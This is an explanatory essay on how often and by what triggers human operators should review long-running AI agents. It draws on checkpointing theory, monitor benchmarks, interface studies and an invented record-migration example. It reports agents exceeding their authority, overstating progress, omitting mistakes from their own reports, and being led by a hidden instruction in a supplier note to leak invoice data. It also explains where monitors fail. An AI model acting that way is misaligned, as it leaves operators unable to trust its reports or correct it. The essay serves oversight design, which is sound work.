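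Crashes are also easy to notice, but an agent's mistakes often aren't. Saxena and colleagues argue that if detecting an error takes longer than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than that delay. In one of their examples, a two-minute delay raises the best interval from 1.4 minutes to just over two. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) instead finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation however late the error is detected. The two papers count lost work differently. Saxena and colleagues round the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so it adds no lost work once the interval is longer than the delay. The 2013 paper treats the delay as a fixed loss, whatever the interval. That seems closer to an agent's situation, since any work the agent builds on a mistake is suspect whether or not a save happened in between. In either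 case the operator needs several old save points, as Saxena and colleagues advise, because the newest may already contain the error.

### Tests with agents and with people

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts Young's reasoning to an agent whose work a checker examines every k steps. If the check fails, the agent redoes the whole stretch, so it loses all k steps rather than an average of half, and the factor of 2 disappears from Young's formula. When errors are rare and a check takes v times as much work as a step, the best k is roughly √(v/ε), where ε is the chance of an error at each step.

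They tested an exact version of this law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps with an error rate of about 5% per step. When they counted a check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the tested interval that required the least total work was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. The conditions were favourable because the checker was a program that never made a mistake and the researchers chose how much work a check counted as.

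They also show that if the time a check takes is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best policy is to check after every step. This applies to an operator who reads the full trace, because waiting longer only means having more to read. Infrequent reviews save time only to the extent that part of each review takes the same time regardless of how many steps it covers. If half of the 10 minutes in the earlier example were fixed and the rest grew with the length of the run, the best interval would be 1.8 hours.

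For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight participants supervise commercial agents. Participants who found a wrong result usually reviewed the history from the beginning, located the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built a model of this process that estimates how long each part takes and places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person worked both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end.

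Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. When the agent made its mistake early, they cut it by about 29%. When the mistake came late, checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower, because participants had already spent time on reviews that found nothing. Each confirmation took 38% less time than a single check at the end because participants had fewer steps to think about, so in this setting review time did grow with the interval between checkpoints. In simulations of the same tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that tasks took longer with very few or very many checkpoints, much as in the table above. However, the participants sat and waited for the agent and nearly every task contained an error, neither of which is true when someone leaves an agent to work overnight.

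Both studies fix the error rate in advance, but in practice it varies from run to run. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had a monitor inspect a coding agent and advise it every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent worked on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark. Without help, it had failed 155 of them and solved 145. With inspections every 3 steps, it solved 37 of the 155 it had failed, compared with 22 when inspections came every 15 steps. On the 145 it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent inspection mostly added expense there.

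Nobody knows at the start of a run which group it belongs to, so *Cadence* adjusts the interval as the run proceeds. The interval grows by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, after each inspection that finds nothing worse than minor lapses, and returns to its starting length when the monitor finds a serious problem. With this rule, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did without a monitor, and another solved 47 more, though these gains combine the effects of the timing and the monitor's advice. An operator could follow the same rule by waiting a little longer after every uneventful review. This is risky because the operator reads the agent's own account, while the monitor in *Cadence* reads the trace. If the agent left out its mistakes, the operator would wait longer and longer between reviews.

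### Damage that cannot be undone and attention that runs out

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops at the next review. Some mistakes do all their damage at once, such as deleting the only copy of a folder or paying the wrong account. If these happen m times an hour and each does damage D, they add mD to the hourly loss. That term does not depend on the review interval T, so the best interval is the same however large D is. The operator has to prevent such actions or approve them beforehand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which counts only time, leaves this out, and they suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

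Other actions can be reversed only for a limited time. In the migration, the operator had just over 24 hours between the agent's acceptance and the cancellation deadline, so a daily report sent at any hour would have arrived in time. If the supplier had allowed six hours, a daily report would have had only a one-in-four chance of arriving before the deadline. An average rate of damage doesn't reflect this difference. When an agent can make commitments, the operator should base the reporting interval on the shortest cancellation period the agent is likely to accept, or forbid the agent to accept cancellation periods shorter than the interval.

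The formula also assumes that the operator stays equally attentive however many reports arrive. When detection is poor, the formula gives a shorter interval, but more frequent reviews may make detection worse. In the example with p at 0.5, shortening the interval from 2.6 hours to 1.5 reduces the total time lost from 15.5 minutes per hour to 13.4. But if the extra reports tire the operator and p drops to 0.4, the total rises to 15.6, so the operator does nearly twice as many reviews with no benefit.

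At 2.6-hour intervals, reviewing one agent takes almost four minutes of each hour, so an operator with 15 agents would spend 58 minutes of every hour on reviews. The operator would have to use longer intervals than the formula gives or hand some of the reading to a monitor.

### How often people ask an AI to check in

People who delegate work rarely calculate an interval between checkpoints. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied what they ask for instead. The researchers recruited 16 professionals from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all experienced users of AI agents. Each chose a project that would take a few months, then spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI. The researchers varied the order and interviewed the participants afterwards.

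Seven participants set conditions for when the AI had to check in. One wanted the AI to send a message at least once a day about what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do the next day and whether its thinking had changed, and to get in touch sooner if it was uncertain. Another asked for a document of findings and prototypes, updated every 24 hours. A third, planning a literature review, required the AI to get its search criteria approved before searching and to send regular messages about anything ambiguous. By contrast, a participant writing for a human colleague proposed only to check in "at our next meeting in 2 weeks".

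Interview participants said they trusted a colleague to work out what they really wanted and to question a bad assumption, but they expected an AI to pick a direction and "steamroll right ahead". Several also hoped check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up.

The derivation above gives some support to that last reason. If an agent works 14 times as fast as a colleague and makes as many mistakes for the same amount of work, both λ and c are 14 times as high. The best interval is then 14 times shorter, a day instead of a fortnight. Doubts about the AI's judgement would shorten it further. The daily and fortnightly figures are examples from individual participants, not averages.

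The study shows what experienced users at one technology company wanted, but not whether daily check-ins worked, because nobody in it ran an agent on these instructions. Petridis and colleagues propose that before an AI starts, it should suggest check-ins at milestones and likely ambiguities and agree on them with the user, but they have not tested this either.

Older evidence also suggests that people check more often than they need to. Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and let them choose how far ahead to predict. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when those were the best strategy. An operator who asks for hourly reports may be doing so partly because not knowing is uncomfortable, and some of those reports won't be worth the time they take.

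### Interruptions and notifications

A review that interrupts other work takes up more time than the reading itself. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on interruptions. The standard account treats the resumption lag, the time a person needs to get back into the task they left, as the main drawback of an interruption. Studies of notification timing found that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints in a person's work. If getting back into a task takes 10 minutes, a 10-minute review takes up 20 minutes of the operator's time, and the best interval in the example rises from 2.6 hours to 3.7. An operator who reads the summary between two tasks avoids most of that extra time.

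The operator's breakpoints are the ones that matter here, and they may not coincide with the agent's milestones. A milestone is a good time to write a summary because the work is in a tidy state. If nothing in the summary is urgent, the agent can hold it until the operator finishes a meeting or comes back from lunch. Scheduling checkpoints by clock time helps with this because operators know roughly when their breaks will fall.

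Pu and colleagues studied waits of a few minutes. They interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and most said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes but felt they were wasting time. Eleven also switched to other work, which fragmented their attention. The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's that points out decisions the agent has made and suggests directions to explore. In an experiment, 16 people each worked on tasks with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from their task, felt less distracted and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher mental workload. Suggestions that came too often or concerned decisions too many steps ahead added to the load. The finding may not apply to runs of several hours, when the operator is supposed to leave, but it does suggest that even relevant information uses up attention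 when someone has nothing else to do.

Very short messages can leave users unsure what an agent is doing or whether it needs them. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, followed 16 programmers who use screen readers (software that reads the display aloud) as they worked with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot over two weeks. In agent mode, the assistant repeatedly announced "Working" and "Progress", and participants could not tell whether it was running code or repairing a mistake. When it needed permission to run a command, it announced that action was required and then went back to announcing progress, so some did not realise it was waiting for them. Those who missed a message had no easy way to recover it.

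The same announcements were also too frequent. One participant had to listen again to sentences that a progress message had interrupted. Another, who did other work while the agent ran, tried to ignore the sounds and wanted to be alerted only when he had to act. People who can see the screen can glance at a status line, so constant announcements probably bother them less, but they can just as easily miss a request for action among routine updates.

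The researchers recommend letting users check the agent's status at any time and silence everything except requests for their input. A long-running agent could save its scheduled summaries to a fixed place, where the latest one is always available, and alert the operator only when it needs a reply. The operator must then remember to look. A calendar reminder set for a time the operator chooses would be enough, and it would still work if the agent had stopped.

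## Checkpoints triggered by divergence

If the migration agent reports only at six every evening and makes a bad promise at nine in the morning, the operator doesn't hear about it for nine hours. A trigger is a rule or judgement that prompts an unscheduled checkpoint when the run has diverged from something the operator was relying on.

### Five kinds of divergence

A run can diverge from the operator's instructions, the plan the operator accepted, the agent's earlier beliefs, the progress the operator expected, or the authority the operator granted. The record migration can illustrate all five if we add two invented details, a Friday belief and a slow copy.

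| Divergence from | What the trigger needs for comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator's original request | The operator asked for two million customers, and the agent's script leaves out 14,000 |
| Accepted plan | The last plan the operator agreed to | The plan included a rehearsal of the return to the old database, and the agent has not held one |
| Earlier belief | What the agent last reported as true | On Friday the agent reported that the old records were complete, and on Saturday the validation finds 14,000 without an email address |
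| Expected progress | An estimate from before the work began | The agent expected to copy the records in two hours, and after six it has copied a third of them |
| Granted authority | A list of what the agent may do without asking | The agent could propose a time for the switchover, and it accepted one |

A single event can appear in several rows. For example, skipping the 14,000 customers departs from both the instructions and the first step of the plan. The middle column matters more than the exact classification. As with omissions, an operator who never asked for an estimate cannot get an alert that the copy is late.

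A changed belief is often the earliest sign of trouble. The validation failed at 02:10 on Saturday, six minutes before the agent edited the script and more than a day before it accepted the switchover. A checkpoint triggered by any change in the agent's belief that the records were complete would have alerted the operator before either mistake.

An agent should report a departure from the plan even when it thinks the departure was right. Suppose the plan tells it to empty the new database before copying the records again. It finds that the supplier's engineers have begun loading the retailer's price list there, so it copies the customers into a separate area instead. Most operators would have wanted that, but this one may have promised the supplier an empty database. A trigger that compares the run with the old plan will also keep firing at sensible steps until the operator accepts a new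 plan. And the agent may be wrong about the departure. If agents had to report only their wrong departures, an agent that misjudged one would leave it out.

If nothing is lost by waiting, the agent can continue and mention the separate area in its next scheduled summary. It should call a checkpoint immediately if the operator would soon be unable to reverse the decision.

### Event-based and periodic sampling

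Control engineers face a similar choice when they decide how often a controller should measure and correct a machine. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares two methods of keeping a quantity x near zero while random disturbances push it around. A periodic controller acts every h units of time. An event-based controller acts only when x reaches a limit, d or −d, and resets x to zero.

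In their simplest system, x drifts at random, and its variance (the average squared distance from zero) grows by one for every unit of time. If a periodic controller resets x to zero every h units, the variance climbs from 0 to h between resets and averages h/2. Under event-based control, x takes d² units of time on average to reach a limit. It spends most of that time near zero, and its variance works out at d²/6. For a fair comparison both controllers should act equally often on average, so d² must equal h:

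periodic variance = h/2, event-based variance = h/6

With the same number of corrections, the event-based controller has a third of the periodic controller's variance. The periodic controller makes some of its corrections when x is already close to zero, and at other times x wanders far from zero before the next correction is due. Conventional periodic controllers apply a steady correction until the next sample instead of resetting x at once, and their variance is 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times that of the event-based controller.

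The result assumes that a single number measures the divergence, that the disturbances are random, and that each correction brings x exactly back to zero. An agent's run meets these conditions only loosely. In *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), the same two engineers claim better performance only for "some simple systems". They also found that the advantage of triggers was larger in unstable systems, where a deviation grows by itself, and that it increased as samples became less frequent. An agent that builds further work on a mistake is probably closer to an unstable system than to random drift, which favours triggers for agents.

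The most demanding condition is that something has to monitor x continuously to detect when it reaches the limit. Event-based sampling reduces the number of corrections but not the number of measurements. Åström and Bernhardsson note that rapid checks at a fixed rate work almost as well if they are much more frequent than the corrections. A machine's sensor can easily take readings that often. For an agent, the sensor has to be a fixed rule, the agent's own judgement or a separate monitor, and each of these misses some divergences.

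### Fixed rules and the problem of stagnation

A fixed rule compares something countable with a limit. The harness can call the operator when spending passes £500, when the number of records falls, or when the agent writes to anybody outside the company. Running such rules at every step takes almost no computation, and the agent's arguments cannot change the result. They work best for checking authority and progress. A rule about outside email would have fired at 11:34 on Sunday, when the migration agent accepted the switchover, with more than 24 hours left to cancel. It would also have fired at 09:05 for a harmless enquiry, because it applies to every outside email regardless of content.

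*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists rules for detecting stagnation, in which an agent keeps working without getting closer to its goal. The harness can check whether an action and its result exactly match a recent pair, or whether the similarity score between consecutive steps exceeds 0.95. It can also raise an alert when a measure of progress has not improved for a set number of steps, or when the score from an automatic checker has levelled off. The guide's examples of progress measures include tests passed, subtasks completed and lines of code changed. Lines changed is a poor choice because an agent could score well by repeatedly rewriting the same function.

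An agent can stagnate without repeating itself. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit the sign-up pages of a web application to attract more sign-ups, making one change per cycle for six cycles. A simulator that the agent could not access counted how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors signed up. They compared three gates for deciding whether to keep each change. The first accepted any change the agent called an improvement. The second was a stronger model, instructed to reject by default, that read the pages, the change and its own past verdicts. The third used only the simulator's count. They ran the experiment three times with each gate.

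The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the sign-up count did not rise in 56% of them. In one run with the lenient gate, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial, all accepted marketing practice, and sign-ups fell to 91. A rule based on repeated actions would probably have missed this decline, because the agent tried something new each time.

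The stronger model was more critical, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. When Park and Choi replaced the hidden count with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, the same model made no mistakes. They conclude that what the judge can see matters more than how capable it is. This was a small pilot with one agent model. The simulated visitors also had fixed tastes that knowledge of real customers would not have revealed, so a good judge might do better on a real website. Still, Park and Choi had seen the same pattern in a live deployment, where an agent's cycles kept passing its own review while real results stagnated.

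An operator who wants a trigger for stagnation should therefore base it on a figure from outside the agent's text, such as sales system data or a count of records. The figure also has to reflect what the operator wants. In one cycle, the agent removed the step that verifies email addresses. The simulator counted this as an improvement, but the judge objected that it only added unverified sign-ups.

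### When an agent should ask

The agent's own judgement can cover divergences that no rule can count, such as an instruction with two plausible readings. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that has the agent rate, from 0 to 1, how much a request leaves open before acting on it. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. Lowering the threshold produces more questions, but the rating comes from the same model that would otherwise make the wrong assumption. If the model does not consider that "customers" might exclude closed accounts, the rating will be low and it will not ask.

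Separating the search for missing information from the coding seems to help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed details from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, and tested a system that assigns the two jobs to separate parts. It solved 69.4% of the tasks, close to what agents achieve with complete instructions, while a single agent solved 61.2%. The system asked few questions on simple tasks.

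However, *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both this approach and prompting the agent to ask when it needs to often miss necessary questions. CONTRA first collects a broad set of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the code. In the paper's own comparison, with a limit of five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones on all four coding agents tested.

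A question can also trigger a checkpoint when nobody is available to answer it. If the migration agent had asked at 02:14 on Saturday whether to skip records with no email address, the operator would have been asleep. The agent could have recorded the question, continued with work that did not depend on the answer, and left the 14,000 records until morning.

These experiments test whether agents notice gaps in their instructions, so they don't show whether an agent would notice that it had exceeded its authority. An agent that exceeds its authority has often concluded that the action was allowed. The main reason to add a monitor is therefore that it reads the trace without having made the decisions in it.

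### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a run has 400 steps, and a divergence begins at four of them. A monitor examines every step, catches 80% of the divergences and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless steps. Both rates sound respectable. The monitor raises about three true alerts (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and about 20 false ones (0.05 × 396 = 19.8), so only one alert in seven is real. In general, if π is the share of steps that diverge, s the share of divergences that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless steps that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is:

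πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

At three minutes per alert, the operator spends an hour on false alarms and about ten minutes on real ones. Someone who has dismissed a dozen alerts in a row is also likely to read the next one less carefully.

A monitor that caught every divergence would help little, since only 17% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because there are 99 harmless steps for every divergent one. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag at most 0.8% of harmless steps.

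A second monitor could check each alert before the operator sees it. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 2.6 true alerts and one false one would get through. But the combined system would catch 64% of divergences instead of 80%, and two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Alternatively, the monitor could judge longer stretches. With 20 stretches of 20 steps, four of them containing a divergence, the same error rates would give 3.2 true alerts and only 0.8 false ones. But longer stretches are harder to judge, so the error rates would probably get worse.

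### How well monitors find the decisions that matter

In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitors can find the decisions in software work that a user ought to check. It has three sets of 100 cases:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 conditions from the documents that describe what programs should do. The monitor reads the program and has to identify behaviour that the shortened document leaves open. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of models.
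- In SilentSwap, the document is complete, but the researchers changed five behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests do not detect. One example replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser one based on similar meaning.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees the session up to that point and has to name the decision that most needs the user's confirmation, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

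SilentSwap tests for divergence from instructions, while SpecGAP tests for gaps that let an agent make choices without departing from any instruction. Of the three, FeedbackTrace is the closest to what an agent's operator would face.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models twice, once on the raw code or trace and once with an "evidence graph" built from it. An ordinary program with no language model builds the graph. It splits the code or trace into small pieces and records the source of each. It then groups pieces that belong to the same activity, so that a group from a session contains what the user demanded, what the agent did and how it responded. Finally, it groups related activities and links them. The monitor reads a view of this graph arranged around the task and makes the judgement itself.

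The scores below run from 0 to 1. The number before each arrow is the result on raw material, and the number after it is the result with the graph. For SpecGAP, the score combines how many missing conditions the monitor found with how many of its findings were right. For SilentSwap, it measures whether the monitor pointed to the changed lines. For FeedbackTrace, it measures how closely the monitor's answer matched the decision the user disputed.

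| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
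| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

Even with the graph, the best monitor scored only 0.52 on the real sessions. Monitors were also told that every session contained a decision worth raising, which no monitor of a live run can assume. Two language models graded the SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace answers. Their FeedbackTrace grades differed by almost 0.1 on average, so small differences between monitors in that column mean little.

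The graph helped more with finding the relevant code than with understanding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating changes in SilentSwap rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on real sessions. In every case, the relevant events had been in view and the monitor had misjudged them, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed those failures.

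The monitors did worse on longer inputs. Sun and colleagues sorted the cases by length and averaged the results of the same three monitors on raw material. The monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of the real sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. Using the graph recovered 11 percentage points of that loss. The score for locating changes in SilentSwap fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The short and long groups contain different cases, so the longer sessions may also have been harder for other reasons. The typical session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an agent running for a weekend could easily produce more.

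In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tested for false alarms with 50 cases that warranted an alert and 50 that did not from each of the three sets. On the real sessions without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the cases that warranted an alert and 88% of those that did not, so its alerts barely distinguished the two. With the graph, it flagged 94% and 84%. Kimi K3's detection rate rose from 50% to 58% with the graph, and its false alarm rate fell from 40% to 30%. GLM-5.3's detection rate rose from 46% to 54%, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. Monitors did better on altered code, where GLM-5.3 with the graph caught 76% and wrongly flagged 12%. The graph raised detection in all nine combinations of monitor and test set and reduced false alarms in eight.

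Half of the cases in that appendix warranted an alert, a far higher share than most operators would see. If only one session in ten warranted one, GLM-5.3 with the graph would raise about five true alerts and 14 false ones in 100 sessions, while Luna would raise nine true and 76 false. An operator could use GLM-5.3's alerts to decide which sessions to read first, but neither set of alerts would justify waking someone up.

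### Five research tasks with and without reviews

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fixed rules start a review when Codex has read a plan it intends to carry out. They also start one before it finishes a response if, for example, a tool has failed, its approach has changed materially, or it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. Codex then conducts the review itself, using a checklist and evidence from the graph, so the process is closer to a required self-check than to a separate monitor.

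They adapted five problems that people had publicly reported in automated research, and ran each once without the reviews and once with them:

- A plan asked for the best setting of a classifier but did not rank accuracy against recall, the share of true cases that it finds. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00, the other 0.80 and 0.33. Without reviews, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained the assumption only in its final report. With them it asked first, and the user chose accuracy too.
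- A method of running experiments failed, and Codex switched to a fallback that handled random numbers differently across 24 problems. Without reviews it disclosed the switch but not this effect. With them it restored the original randomisation, ran the comparison again and found a slightly larger improvement.
- Extra training data raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120. Without reviews, Codex delivered the new version. With them, it found that eight of the 80 added samples came from altered copies of the test data, and kept the old version.
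- Four checks of a connection to an outside service passed. The reviews revealed that they had used a stored response and sent no live request, so Codex withdrew its claim to have verified the connection.
- One training method beat another after far more tuning. With reviews, Codex reported that it had tried 99 configurations of the winner and one of the loser, and that the method alone might not explain the gain.

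The fallback is a real example of a justified departure from the plan. Codex had good reason to switch and reported the switch, but a user would have needed to know what it changed to judge the result. A checkpoint triggered by a departure should therefore require the agent to report the consequences as well as the departure itself.

The cases show that such reviews can work, but not how often. With a single run each way, chance may account for some of the differences. Every task also contained a known problem, so the cases don't show how many needless questions the reviews would raise in ordinary work.

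### Deep Space 1 and the meaning of silence

NASA tried triggered reporting long before language models, on Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in 1998 to test new technology. Contact with a distant spacecraft requires time on the Deep Space Network's large antennas, which many missions share. *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* bases its estimate of tracking costs on two contacts a week through a 34-metre antenna.

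*Beacon Monitor Operations*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes the beacon monitor experiment, in which onboard software summarised the spacecraft's engineering data and assessed its overall health. The software then chose one of four radio tones to indicate how urgently the spacecraft needed contact. A small antenna and a cheap receiver could pick up the tone. If the tone indicated that contact was needed, engineers scheduled a large antenna and received a summary of what had happened since the last contact.

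The operator's attention corresponds to the large antenna in this comparison, and a scale of urgency would help protect it. A promise by the agent that becomes hard to withdraw at noon warrants a phone call, while a justified change of method can wait for the evening summary. AgentMonBench has its monitors apply a simple version of this scale by labeling each decision as one they must disclose or one merely worth disclosing.

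One of the tones could mean that the spacecraft was fine. If the spacecraft transmitted only when it was in trouble, engineers who heard nothing would not know whether it was healthy, its transmitter had failed or their own receiver was pointing the wrong way. When a healthy spacecraft also sends a tone, silence means that something is wrong. The tone can still mislead, because the software would report good health during a fault it had no check for.

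If an agent reports only when a trigger fires, its operator can't tell what silence means. The work may be going well, or the agent may have crashed, the monitor may have stopped reading partway through, the alert may have gone to a spam folder, or the monitor may have detected a divergence and classified it as harmless. Even a monitor that is working properly misses some divergences. In a run with four divergences, a monitor with an independent 80% chance of catching each has a 59% chance of missing at least one.

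A short automatic signal at fixed times can rule out most of the mechanical explanations. Every hour, the harness might send a line with the agent's current step, the last step the monitor read and the number of alerts. It should take these figures from its own records, because a message from the agent that all is well shows only that the agent can still produce text. The signal doesn't reveal divergences that the monitor read but didn't flag, so the operator still needs full summaries on a schedule.

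Good triggers allow the scheduled summaries to be less frequent. If triggers caught 80% of divergences immediately, scheduled reviews would have to catch only the remaining fifth, and the best interval in the earlier example would grow by a factor of √5, from 2.6 hours to 5.8. That estimate is probably too high, because the divergences a monitor misses may also be the hardest to see in a summary.

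## What makes a briefing comprehensible

A summary that arrives in time is still useless if the operator can't understand it. Information is available if the operator could look it up, and usable if they can also find it in the few minutes they have, see that it matters and connect it with related facts. A complete log makes information available but does little to make it usable. The migration agent's log contained the supplier's cancellation terms from Sunday morning onwards, but they were in one email among about 900 steps, and the operator had no particular reason to open it.

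*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the log contains every fact, but a reader could still miss that an action is forbidden. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would break the user's instruction because of the raw rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

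Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 such requests on one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but placed a sentence about the combined effect directly above the decision buttons and linked it to the supporting events.

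| Screen | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 77% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, reorganised | 82% | 33 seconds |

Adding information produced most of the improvement in comprehension. Reorganising the information added about five percentage points, with a statistical interval from −4 to 15, so the true effect may be zero. The evidence for a saving in time was a little clearer. But these tasks had at most 12 steps, and a patient reader could read the whole log in half a minute. Nobody can read a 900-step log that quickly, so organisation probably matters more for longer runs.

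### Coming back to a finished run

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. The agents' runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. Nine of the 12 participants typically spent at least an hour making sense of the results, and three of those spent two hours or more. One participant's runs took 5 to 30 minutes, and understanding them took 30 minutes to an hour.

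All 12 people had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000, although the limit was visible in the code. Another caught a single wrong condition in a program that had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert in the field. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, then found an error in how it had carried the plan out.

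Several participants had built their own aids. A neuroscientist made a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, stages of the task as columns, and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells, because the pattern was hard to see across separate reports. Participants also said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that draws a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and each later node is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each one it ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. A second view arranges the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in any of six layouts, including a table, a timeline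 and a graph that shows which items support others.

To test Atlas, 14 researchers each supplied two questions from their own work. An agent investigated each question unattended, for 84 minutes on average. A typical run produced about 170 items, mostly papers, and recorded 22 deferred options and six rejected ones. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The transcript in the ordinary workspace also included the deferred and rejected options, and the researchers could ask the agent for summaries or diagrams.

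| Median rating | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what the run produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided. Eight used the deferred and rejected paths as a source of ideas for their next step, though the ordinary workspace's transcript contained similar material. Atlas helped less with connecting the work to the goal, and five participants rated the two workspaces equally on this. Three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace, largely because they were still learning Atlas.

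Six of the participants later used Atlas for about a week. One had read a chat summary suggesting that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. The participant had understood the summary, which was short and easy to read, but it gave them a false belief.

The comparison is small and relies on participants' own ratings. Suh and colleagues did not count how many errors people caught, and they acknowledge that the study can't show whether Atlas improves checking. One of the three questions behind the 6.0 rating also asked whether participants could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued, which the tree shows directly. The runs reviewed in the ordinary workspace were also larger, averaging 190 items compared with 151, which may explain some of the extra workload.

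*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, did measure performance. Eight people answered questions about agent runs, using either a standard dashboard or a new interface that offered the same categories of information. With the new interface they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, although one score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. This is good evidence that layout affects how quickly people find things. But the researchers supplied the questions and told participants where to look, so the study didn't test whether people notice a problem without being prompted, as the researcher with 20 samples needed to do with the limit.

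### Structured traces and raw logs

A log lists events in the order they happened, but an operator often needs to know which results depend on which. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) uses a second model to draw a graph of these dependencies while a research agent works. When the agent reports a completed subtask, the second model turns the report into a node and decides which earlier nodes it depends on. An ordinary program rejects entries that refer to missing nodes or create a circular dependency.

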